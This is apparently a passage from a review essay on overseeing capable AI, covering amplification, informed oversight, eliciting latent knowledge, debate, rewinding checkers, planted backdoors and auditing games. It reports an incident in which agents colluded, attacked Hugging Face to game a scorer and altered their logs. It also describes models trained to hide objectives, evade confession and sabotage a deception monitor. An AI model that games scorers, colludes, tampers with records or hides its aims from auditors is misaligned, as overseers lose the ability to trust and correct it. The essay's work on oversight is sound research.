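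The commenter thought that whether work can be divided among many people depends on the size of the pieces. Large teams of scientists who each think for a week could plausibly reproduce any intellectual progress, because a week is long enough to absorb what others have found and add to it. Ten million scientists with ten minutes each probably couldn't match a single scientist with a week, although together they would have about 190 years of thinking time. Another commenter added that hard problems often require a researcher to keep a lot in mind at once, so a newcomer might spend the whole week just catching up before handing over to the next one.

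Christiano replied that people can divide up knowledge as well as work. A theory might be the only one that satisfies conditions A and B, for example, with one person responsible for A and another for B. Whatever people can write down formally, they can distribute, and intuition mostly serves to reach the same conclusions faster. (A skill that exists only as habits in one expert's brain is an exception, as he acknowledges. In that case he would have the system learn again from the original data.)

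Experiments can test all this, and one defender of the proposal predicted good demonstrations within a year or two. Two years later, the same person said that the demonstrations had not materialised and that progress was reasonable but much slower than hoped. Premise 2 therefore had less support by then than its defenders had expected, at least for processes that do something as hard as inventing a new algorithm. However, one failed forecast doesn't show that people can't split hard thinking into small pieces.

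### Keeping the overseer ahead

If the process is more capable than its overseer, inspection may only give it another target to manipulate. Yudkowsky imagines training a system to win the approval of people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day. If the system is much smarter than they are, he expects it to manipulate them, because people "are not secure systems".

Christiano accepts this and tries to avoid the situation by moving in small steps. Write $A_n$ for the $n$th agent in a series and $H[A_n]$ for Hugh with many copies of $A_n$ to help him. Hugh and his helpers oversee the training of the next agent, $A_{n+1}$, which then helps him to oversee the one after. The scheme needs

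$$\text{capability of } H[A_n] \; > \; \text{capability of } A_{n+1}$$

at every step. If many copies of an agent are no better than one at some kind of task, such as inventing a technique in a new field, the inequality fails for that task and the agent can get ahead of its overseers there. Christiano also agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He thinks this is enough, because he expects people with unlimited time to reach good enough answers.

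A defender in the comments fell back on a weaker claim, that even without amplification the overseer need not be far behind, because developers will have built a slightly less capable system before a more capable one. That would avoid the enormous gap in Yudkowsky's example, but a slightly weaker overseer would still not satisfy premise 3.

The premise is most likely to hold when the crawler runs on a smaller model than the agent that started it. If both run on the same model, the crawler is about as capable as its overseer, which then has to rely on extra time, more copies and good records. Even a more capable overseer isn't enough if the crawler has read a thousand pages that the overseer hasn't. For this problem, Christiano relies on informed oversight, in which the overseer knows everything relevant that the process knows about its own action. He said that a proof that this is impossible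 would largely convince him he was doomed.

### Inspections that need inspecting

To find out what a plan would do, an inspector may have to search for situations in which it does something odd. That search might itself produce an unaligned process, so somebody would have to inspect the search too.

Suppose searches can be graded by difficulty. If inspecting the results of a search of difficulty $D$ takes only searches of difficulty $D-1$ or less, then a search of difficulty 20 needs at most 20 layers of inspection, and people can check the last layer directly. But if inspection takes even one search as hard as the original, the layers never end. Christiano expects the searches to get easier. When a search finds a hypothesis containing a daemon, the inspector only has to repeat the kind of searching the daemon does to make sense of the world, which should be easier than the search that found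 the daemon. This is plausible but unproven, because a few lines of code can behave in ways that are very hard to predict without running them.

There is a sharper version of the problem. People sometimes solve problems by a flash of insight that they can't break into steps. A system without such insight could try an enormous number of proposals and keep the first one that an evaluator accepts. As Christiano points out, this is a powerful optimisation, and it may find a proposal that attacks the evaluator. Let $p_s$ be the share of proposals that really solve the problem and $p_f$ the share that don't but fool the evaluator. If the evaluator accepts every real solution, the first accepted proposal is a fraud with probability

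$$\frac{p_f}{p_f + p_s}$$

If an evaluator is fooled by only one proposal in a million, but only one in ten million is a real solution, ten out of eleven accepted proposals will be false. To reduce that share of false proposals to 1%, the evaluator must accept no more than about one false proposal in a billion. Harder problems have rarer solutions, so they need more secure evaluators, even if the proposals are random and nothing among them is trying to cheat.

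Christiano answers that the evaluator can be much larger than the search, and that people may be able to divide the work of evaluating a solution even when they can't divide the insight needed to find it. He agrees that this only replaces the problem of finding a good solution with the problem of judging securely whether a solution is good. That still helps in many cases. For example, seeing that a crawler's plan involves registering an account takes less time than thinking of the plan did. It helps less when an overseer has to judge a plan with ten thousand steps on unfamiliar websites.

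### A whole that no part understands

Yudkowsky's main objection is to premise 5. He had asked Christiano what an amplified overseer would look like in practice, and Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, without any of them understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment in which the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who speaks only English following written rules for handling Chinese symbols, so well that the replies pass for fluent Chinese. Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese, because the person in it doesn't.

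Yudkowsky thinks the inference fails for alignment as well as for understanding. The room can understand Chinese even if the person inside doesn't, in which case that person can't use the room to order the food they like. Similarly, good people could operate the parts of a machine that designs a new algorithm. Their goodness wouldn't affect what the algorithm is for, because none of them would understand it. Letting them break the rules wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell when to do so.

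The planning crawler shows how small such a bureaucracy can be. Suppose three honest clerks do its planning and never meet. The first lists things a crawler could do: crawl for two hours, set up a copy that stops at the same time, or set up a copy that runs for another day. The second works out the crawling hours for each option and multiplies them by 40 pages an hour, which gives 80, 120 and 1,080 pages. The third returns the option with the largest number. An overseer could approve each clerk's work, but together the clerks form an unaligned optimiser, because they generate candidates, score them and choose the copy that the agent would never have allowed.

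So premise 5 is false if the parts are the clerks. Counting every combination of parts as a part would make the premise true but trivial, because the largest combination is the whole agent. An overseer therefore has to check both the parts and the connections between them. Anyone who read the three clerks' instructions side by side would see the problem, but nobody can read the instructions of a million parts that way.

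Christiano agrees that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimisation, so he doesn't defend the simple form of the premise. He argues that unalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens" but results from particular optimisation pressures. He wants to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimisation inside, combine them in a way that adds capability but no problematic optimisation, and repeat. In the clerks example, the pressure comes from the third clerk, who picks the largest of several numbers that represent effects on the world. In practice, this means looking for strong selection wherever it occurs, even if the people or programs carrying it out are innocent. That seems a better rule than looking for bad intentions, and an overseer could apply it without understanding everything else.

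It isn't clear that anyone can remove all such pressure and keep the capability. A commenter objected that of course there is pressure towards unalignment, since even ordinary people who act for others have interests of their own. Christiano replied that removing the pressure was his goal and not something he claimed to have achieved. He listed three sources that worried him:

- people in the system may optimise deliberately in order to keep up with competitors, and be unable to align what they build
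- ideas may spread because they are good at spreading, as a chain letter does
- a person may sometimes simply start to pursue a harmful goal

The second is a case where selection takes place between the parts, so nobody would find it by examining each of them.

Some commenters compared the scheme to a company, which can do things that no single employee could do or fully understand. One thought companies were only moderately unaligned, because executives have a fair picture of the whole and a small team that goes wrong can't do very much. Another was less hopeful and said that assistants with power over other assistants might start trading favours if they had even a slight wish for their own happiness. Both points suggest looking at which parts can communicate with each other, as well as at what each part is like.

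### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate fully from one another found a way to work together. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string as proof. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models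 and data.

OpenAI says it keeps agents apart in most of its training and testing, though in some runs it lets them delegate work to one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but was tested without its usual filters for cyber misuse.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that some 30 to 40% of its targets are like this. The agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. The agents already had a way to produce the hidden strings, but they believed that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and disqualify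 any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have scored full marks with the method they already had.

The incident wasn't a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, because the agents understood a good deal of what they were doing. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they tended to help their peers. Many parts were therefore doing unaligned optimisation themselves. Premise 5 doesn't cover such cases, so the incident is not a counterexample to it.

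It does count against using the premise to justify checking each agent and then trusting the group, as an overseer would be tempted to do. An isolated agent that wants to fool a scorer is a fairly minor problem. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Part of the reason is that some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. Several crashed or ended their own runs while producing information that only the others could use. This would have been hard to predict from a reward for completing one's own task, but it has ordinary explanations. Some of these agents thought they had already lost their chance of a passing score, others had little of their budget left, and "recruiters" pressured them. One researcher also noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain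 cases.

An agent may also change after its inspection. OpenAI listed "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four patterns behind the incident, according to the Infosecurity Magazine article *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined the attack. Their initial instructions were about a single piece of software and didn't mention Hugging Face, so a check when OpenAI started them could not have found a plan to attack it. On a smaller scale, one of the research agent's sub-agents may be harmless when the overseer examines it and later take on a different job after reading something from another sub-agent.

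The group had its own approval procedures. Agents could veto a proposal or tell others to hold off, and the others often complied. But one agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, received none and went ahead. One particularly active coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was running, and 9 of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. These procedures kept the agents from getting in one another's way, but had no connection to what OpenAI wanted.

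This evidence supports premises 1 and 2 fairly well. The agents worked out in plain words how to fool the scorer, and investigators could read those words piece by piece. However, at least 20% of the agents in the investigators' records showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained altered entries. The alterations the investigators found were small tests, and the reasoning they saw was always about deceiving the scorer, never people. An overseer who inspects a process through its logs still has to prevent the process from editing them.

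OpenAI had some warning that its agents were communicating. Its technical report dates the first unexpected exchanges between them to May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, and that staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. They had looked at the right part of the system and seen that something was wrong, but had not worked out what a larger group of agents could do with the message board.

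The investigation was itself a test of premise 3. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records to study, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers, so they were no more capable than the agents they were inspecting. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case an attacking agent had given a harmful change an innocuous description, and the write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch their AI helpers lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

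## What an overseer can learn about a process's reasons

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could read what the agents planned, because the agents wrote it down. Many processes leave no such text, so an overseer sees only what they produce. Christiano's informed oversight would also give the overseer everything the process knows about how good its own action is. ("Knows" here means only that the process has the information and can use it.)

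### Originals and copies

In Christiano's first example, someone asks an agent for an original painting, and it hands over a close copy of a little-known one. The copy may be very good, and nothing on the canvas shows where it came from. If the agent looked at other pictures while it worked, the overseer can check which ones. But if training stored the picture in the agent's weights, the overseer has no record to check.

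Hugh can still reward copying even if his ratings allow for it. Suppose he values a superb original at 9 and a copy of one at 1, and he knows that one in ten of the superb paintings he receives is a copy. He can't tell which, so he rates each at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, which is right on average. But the agent knows whether it copied. If the best original it can paint is worth 6, it gets a higher rating by copying. As copying spreads, Hugh has to lower his ratings for all superb paintings, including those by honest painters.

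Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the condition that Hugh's ratings fail to meet. Write $R(y)$ for the overseer's rating of a product $y$ and $U(y)$ for its true value. The ratings give the agent the right incentive if, given everything the agent knows,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[U(y)] \quad \text{for every } y$$

The agent then can't expect to gain from any error in the ratings. For the copied painting, the left side is 8.2 and the right side is 1. Hugh could be far cleverer than the agent and still fail the condition because the agent knows a single fact that he doesn't.

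### What a cleverer overseer may not know

Gradient descent fits a process to an enormous amount of data, so the process can pick up regularities that nobody has noticed. Suppose the research agent's crawler has learned from millions of pages that a certain style of product test usually comes from sites that invent their results. Hugh understands any single page better than the crawler does, but he has seen only a few pages in this style. He could study the training data himself, and Christiano thinks this is one reason informed oversight isn't obviously impossible. But Hugh might not find everything that gradient descent found.

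One critic asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action he doesn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an agent that had to give them up under this rule would fall behind agents that didn't. The rule is also hard to apply, because the overseer foresees only some of the consequences of any action.

Judging actions by their results brings back the original problem. In another of Christiano's examples, a person asks an AI to protect a computer network and gives it a high rating whenever no attack shows up. The AI can get that rating by disabling whatever would reveal an attack.

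The same critic suggested that the agent could attach an explanation to each action as a hint. This helps when the overseer has overlooked something good about the action. But he often needs to know what is bad about it, and an agent optimising for a high rating has no incentive to reveal that. Some knowledge also doesn't fit into a hint. If the crawler rates a page as untrustworthy based on ten thousand weak patterns, no short explanation will let Hugh check its judgement.

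Christiano later tried to define how well informed the overseer must be. Roughly, we should trust the overseer's answer to any question over the process's, even after learning what the process believes. If an agent with such an overseer prefers one action because it expects a higher rating, we can trust the rating too. The overseer would have to know which facts the process knows, but would not have to understand every calculation it performs. Whether people with AI assistants can achieve this for a large network is an open question.

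### Faults that nobody aimed at

Even an overseer with perfect knowledge of a process's reasons could miss some harmful optimisation, as the critic pointed out. Training tries many small variations on an agent and keeps those that earn high ratings. One variation might make the agent quote figures to three decimal places, which happens to make Hugh less careful. Like the crawler that learns from citations, this agent has no thoughts about deceiving anyone, because the training procedure does the optimisation that exploits Hugh's weakness.

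A defender of informed oversight replied that training changes an agent gradually, so people could save versions during training, find the last one for which oversight still worked, and restart from there. If oversight never recovers once it has failed, finding that version among 1,000 takes only about 10 inspections, because each inspection can halve the number left to search. The critic objected that the inspections would have to catch every kind of flaw in the overseer's judgement, and that future training methods might change an agent in larger jumps. These objections seem right, but saved versions are still useful because they give an overseer evidence about where a habit came from, and the finished agent may not contain that evidence.

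### Solving the cube and nothing else

Suppose the Rubik's Cube program in Eliezer Yudkowsky's example sends its hidden phone signal for only one scramble. A cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ positions, so a billion random tests would have about one chance in 43 billion of including that scramble.

Yudkowsky saw one clean solution, an exact imitation of a trustworthy person, which would produce only what that person would. He thought an imitation would still be fairly safe if its only known flaw were slightly lower intelligence. But if all we know is that people can't tell the imitation from the person, it could have any side effect that people can't detect. Christiano agreed that exact imitation would work, but he didn't think it was plausible and proposed two other steps.

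First, the overseer should be able to tell when an agent's action serves an unwanted purpose. Christiano would again use informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer has some insight into the agent's thinking. That insight could come, for example, from a second model that learns to explain the agent's actions. Because this model would share the agent's weights, it could draw directly on the ten thousand faint regularities.

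The second step deals with the one bad scramble, which an overseer who judges actions one by one may never see. The task is to find situations in which the agent would behave especially badly, or to show that there are none, either by proof or by understanding the agent's internals well enough. Christiano called both steps hard and said both also depended on amplification working, though he saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.

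### The guarded diamond

The explaining model still has to be trained to tell the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies this problem. Its example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes in the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

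Some of these sequences are far too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a burglar, while another might let the burglar take the diamond and stick a photograph of it over the lens. Both produce the same video, in which the diamond appears safe. To predict the video correctly in the second case, the predictor must have represented the photograph somehow. The aim is to extract this information, so that people could ask whether the diamond is still there without having to work out how the trick was done.

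Extra cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors. But a more sophisticated plan might defeat those too, and they dislike a design in which people keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from their own security system.

The obvious approach is to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, that answers questions by reading the predictor's internal state. People can train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and everyone can see what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in the hard cases.

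### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce.

- The direct translator finds out what the predictor represents and puts it into human terms. Suppose the predictor stores what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault", "in the burglar's bag" or "out of the country". The translator finds the point that contains the diamond and gives the matching description.
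- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

The translator's answer $T(z)$ depends on the predictor's internal state $z$, while the simulator's answer $H(v)$ depends on what a person gets to see, $v$. People judge the easy cases used in training correctly, so $T(z) = H(v)$ in all of them and the two reporters have identical loss. In the case of the photograph, though, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is there.

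More training data of the same kind can't distinguish an accurate translator from a simulator of the person labelling the data. The two give different answers when the person would be fooled, but the person's label is then wrong and matches the simulator's answer. Occasional labelling mistakes also make training favour the simulator. If people mislabel 1% of 10,000 easy cases, an accurate translator conflicts with 100 labels, while a perfect simulator matches them all.

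Giving the labellers more time or AI assistance would make them harder to fool. But a reporter could then simulate the assisted labellers, and the two reporters would still give different answers wherever even those labellers were mistaken. The same problem could arise with a reporter that answers questions about the research agent's search over draft plans. If that reporter were trained on users' answers and asked whether an outline is misleading, it might describe what the user will believe after reading the report.

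The honest reporter may be easier to learn, because the predictor has already computed where the diamond is, and translating that may take less computation than modelling a human observer. Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible at first sight, but they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible predictor that makes it fail. The translation also becomes longer as the predictor's concepts become less like ours. The Alignment Research Center calls this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty in *ARC's first technical report*. Like Demski's argument about harmful optimisers, the argument from Christiano and colleagues shows only that nobody has ruled out the bad reporter, not that training would usually produce it.

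The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a simulator gives the same answer whenever the videos look the same, while a translator's answers vary with what really happened. The counterexample is a reporter that earns this reward by varying its answers at random.

Another approach, proposed in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is to look for predictions produced in an unusual way. Normally the predictor predicts an image of a diamond because a diamond will be there. If it predicts the same image for some other reason, the overseer can reject the plan without knowing what that reason is. The overseer doesn't have to translate the predictor's concepts, but the approach requires a precise definition of when two predictions have the same reason. It could also reject a good plan because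 the plan stops burglars in a new way.

### Setting one AI against another

An agent's hints are unlikely to reveal what is wrong with its action, but a rival might point it out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which one wins. The debaters break the dispute into smaller and smaller claims until the person can settle one directly.

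*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the calculation, and the second objects to a step that uses a code library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version number without reading the program.

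In the original theory of debate, a judge with limited computing power can correctly settle any problem that a computer could solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long the solution would take, provided the debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, the debaters must also have similar ability, and lying must be harder than exposing a lie.

The last condition can fail badly. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims that a huge number is prime, though it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers below it into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob, her opponent, can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If he picks a range,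 Alice divides it into ten smaller ones. With one false claim in ten at each of six levels, random choices would lead him to the flaw in one debate out of a million.

Like Bob, Alice may not know where the flaw is. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after seeing such arguments emerge in experiments on debate. An overseer who judged Alice by whether Bob could refute her would accept an answer that both debaters knew to be wrong.

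### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

A 2024 version of debate avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, but this loses debate's main advantage, that most of the argument never has to appear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead changed Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each part, and Alice then picks a part and says whether his figure is too high or too low. She earns a reward proportional to the error if she is right and loses the same amount if she is wrong. At the bottom level, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

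Bob can assign a 90% probability to each of the claims about the ten ranges. If Alice can't find the false claim, she will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next level, he will be off by at most 0.01. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw as long as Alice can't exploit his uncertainty.

An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires her argument to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion has at most a chance $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong whenever each part has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong, so $\rho = 4$. With a 1% chance of error in each study, the conclusion fails at most 4% of the time. A proof with 100 essential steps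 has $\rho = 100$, so the same 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion worthless.

Let $d$ be the number of levels below the original question. If Alice can answer every part correctly and her argument is stable, the theorem guarantees her an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does. (Both conditions may fail on a small share of questions.) And for any strategy of Alice's, honest or not, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

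$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as one likes if Bob is large enough. Alice can then reach the guaranteed reward only by being right on nearly all questions.

Alice has to use very few parts at each level, because Bob's size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts. That factor is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. It shows only that such a Bob exists, and ordinary training would have to find him. The guarantee is about averages over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the co-authors found and fixed. The current version dates from July 2026.

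If Alice has only an unstable argument, the method rejects it even if it is correct. This is a safe way to fail, but a serious drawback for an overseer looking for hidden purposes. The claim that no part of a cube program sends a signal is false if even one part does. An argument with $q$ essential parts has $\rho = q$, so the reward for honesty is no larger than random checking would provide. The protocol is much better suited to a claim like "most field studies favour heat pumps".

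### Checking a single model

Debate needs two models, and an overseer may trust neither. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask whether a single untrusted model could prove to a much weaker checker that it carried out a stated computation correctly, when some steps depend on human judgement or looking things up. They cite a proof that this is impossible for computations in general. If the result depends on every judgement out of a million, the checker can't be sure of it without checking all of them.

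An overseer can check a computation by sampling its judgements if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the judgements doesn't change the result. Suppose the result stays the same when up to 1% of them change. A wrong result then requires more than 1% of the judgements to be false, and an overseer who checks 300 at random has less than a 5% chance of missing every false one. The hard part is stopping the model from adapting its account of the computation to the overseer's questions.

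*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that resets the model between questions, so the model has no record of earlier questions and can't adjust its answers to fit them. The checker saves the model's state once the model has worked out its answers, and restores that state after each question. In a test that used an image classifier in place of human judgement, the checker needed a median of about 76 judgements, while the largest computation used 67 million. Redoing small computations in full was faster than checking them.

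The method fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could have used their message board for this. The checker also needs a complete description of the computation, which nobody has for a search that training has built into a network's weights. Like stable arguments, robust computations exclude the case an overseer may care about most, a single bad step among a million good ones.

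### Behaviour that no efficient test can find

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved a more direct limit on detection in 2022. They consider a company that trains a model for a customer and secretly plants a behaviour that appears only when someone alters the input in a particular way. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can do this in a way that no efficient test based on running the model can detect. For certain simple kinds of model, the customer can't detect it even with access to all the weights and the training data.

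So no inspection method can be guaranteed to find every bad behaviour in every model in a reasonable time. This doesn't show that ordinary training produces behaviour that is equally well hidden. The company in the proof has a secret and chooses the model to conceal it. Gradient descent involves no such secret. It normally selects for performance on the training data, and a behaviour that never appears there can't improve the score. An overseer who controls training can also inspect earlier saved versions of the model, which the customer in the proof doesn't have.

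These differences are only partly reassuring. A capable unaligned agent that trained a helper could plant such a behaviour on purpose. Developers could also unintentionally select for concealment if they kept changing a model until their inspections found nothing wrong.

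## Experiments in finding hidden objectives

Proofs about the worst case don't measure how often people would find a hidden objective in an actual model. To measure that, researchers need to know the model's objective already, so they deliberately train a model to have a particular one. They then ask someone who doesn't know what it is to look for it. They call this an auditing game.

### A model that flatters its scorer

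Anthropic ran such a game in March 2025. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are networks that stand in for human raters and score a language model's answers during training. Samuel Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to answers that recommend bottled water. The researchers then trained the model to act on the biases and to hide that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes one bias that made hiding part of the objective itself. Reward models supposedly give extremely low scores to any answer that admits that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

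Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Some could only query the model, while others could also examine its internals. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger study.

An investigator who can search the training data may come across the documents about the biases. Another useful tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. People can then try to label each feature by looking at the passages where it is active. When Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, searching the training data and looking inside the model were key to winning. But the invented documents describe the biases explicitly, and the autoencoder in the original game had trained on those documents too. If an objective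 arises by itself, there may be no document that describes it.

The model had learned to conceal its objective when it spoke as the assistant, but investigators could also get round this by having it write the user's next message or continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Marks and colleagues found that the first method revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. With the second method, 25 samples give a 95% chance that at least one will be revealing.

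This depended on how thoroughly the trainers had taught concealment. The replication used Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, and added many rounds of training in which another AI tried to extract a confession. The model had confessed readily before this training, but afterwards it almost never did, even to a questioner who already knew the secret, and both tricks stopped working.

One autoencoder feature inside the model was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places or recommended a film, and also when it read the invented documents. This suggests that these habits share a mechanism. But in the original Llama the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers who picked it out already knew the objective. They ran no game with the new model, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have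 helped a team that didn't know the objective.

### Agents that audit

AI agents can start an auditing game afresh each time, whereas people can play it only once because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports on three such agents.

The first agent could chat with the model from the March game, search its training data and use tools for examining its internals. It found the objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many such agents in parallel and had another combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Ten independent runs at 13% would have a 75% chance of including at least one success, but someone would still have to recognise the right answer. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new game.

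The second agent had the easier job of writing a test for a behaviour that researchers had named. In 88% of runs, the test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This isn't directly comparable with 42%, since the models were different, but it fits a recurring pattern in these experiments, in which auditors do much better when they know what they are looking for.

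The third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to see what would come up, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also produced many transcripts of possible misbehaviour for a human to read. A commenter worried that the agents had missed what seemed to be some of the most dangerous behaviours, including deliberately poor research and programs written only to pass known tests. Ten behaviours are too few to show that more dangerous behaviours are harder to find, though these two examples could easily look like ordinary bad work.

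Anthropic has since used auditing agents, on its released models and in work with OpenAI, to look for reward hacking and other faults. These audits find misbehaviour that nobody planted. But there is no complete list of a released model's faults, so nobody can tell what share the audits find.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

*AuditBench* covers 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic. The researchers trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either invented documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They also trained the models not to confess, either by showing them examples of evasive answers or by both showing them examples and penalising confessions. Combining each behaviour with each pair of training methods produced 56 models.

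The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. If any of the ten was right, the run counted as a success.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and summaries of conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a way to push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
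| Chat, and a helper that puts words into the model's mouth | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a helper that has it write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that has it continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. In each, a helper model writes many different openings, and the model with the hidden behaviour completes them. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat, mostly because the agent used them badly or not at all.

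The averages combine very different results for models trained with documents and models trained with demonstrations. Continuing plain text worked in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained with documents. Since all four groups are the same size, the overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of about 31% for models trained with demonstrations. This makes sense, because a model that has learned to predict documents about its own behaviour will tend to write more of them. For models trained with demonstrations and penalised for confessing, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An objective that arose in ordinary training would probably be more like one learned from demonstrations, since nobody would have written it down for the model to read.

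Tools for looking inside the models helped in some cases. In one group of models sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But the agent often missed the evidence available to it. One model faked solutions to impossible problems by writing programs that stored the answers to known test cases. The autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles. The attempt to make models more honest hindered the agent because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these up.

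Sheshadri and colleagues did not measure false alarms, because every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent worked on that assumption. Allowing ten guesses also makes the success rates look better than they would in practice. An agent that always listed ten common faults of language models, including flattery, would be right about a few of the 14 behaviours without investigating. An overseer who received ten guesses about a crawler, with about an even chance that one was right, would still have to do most of the work of finding out what, if anything, was wrong with it.

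### An audit that included innocent models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include clean models. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and left two others harmless. To make a saboteur, they instructed a model to do damage, recorded its answers, and trained it on those answers without the instruction. The saboteurs behaved badly mainly on Anthropic's own tasks. One was asked to repair a program that monitors AI models for deception. It changed the program's detection functions to return nothing and reported that the program was fixed.

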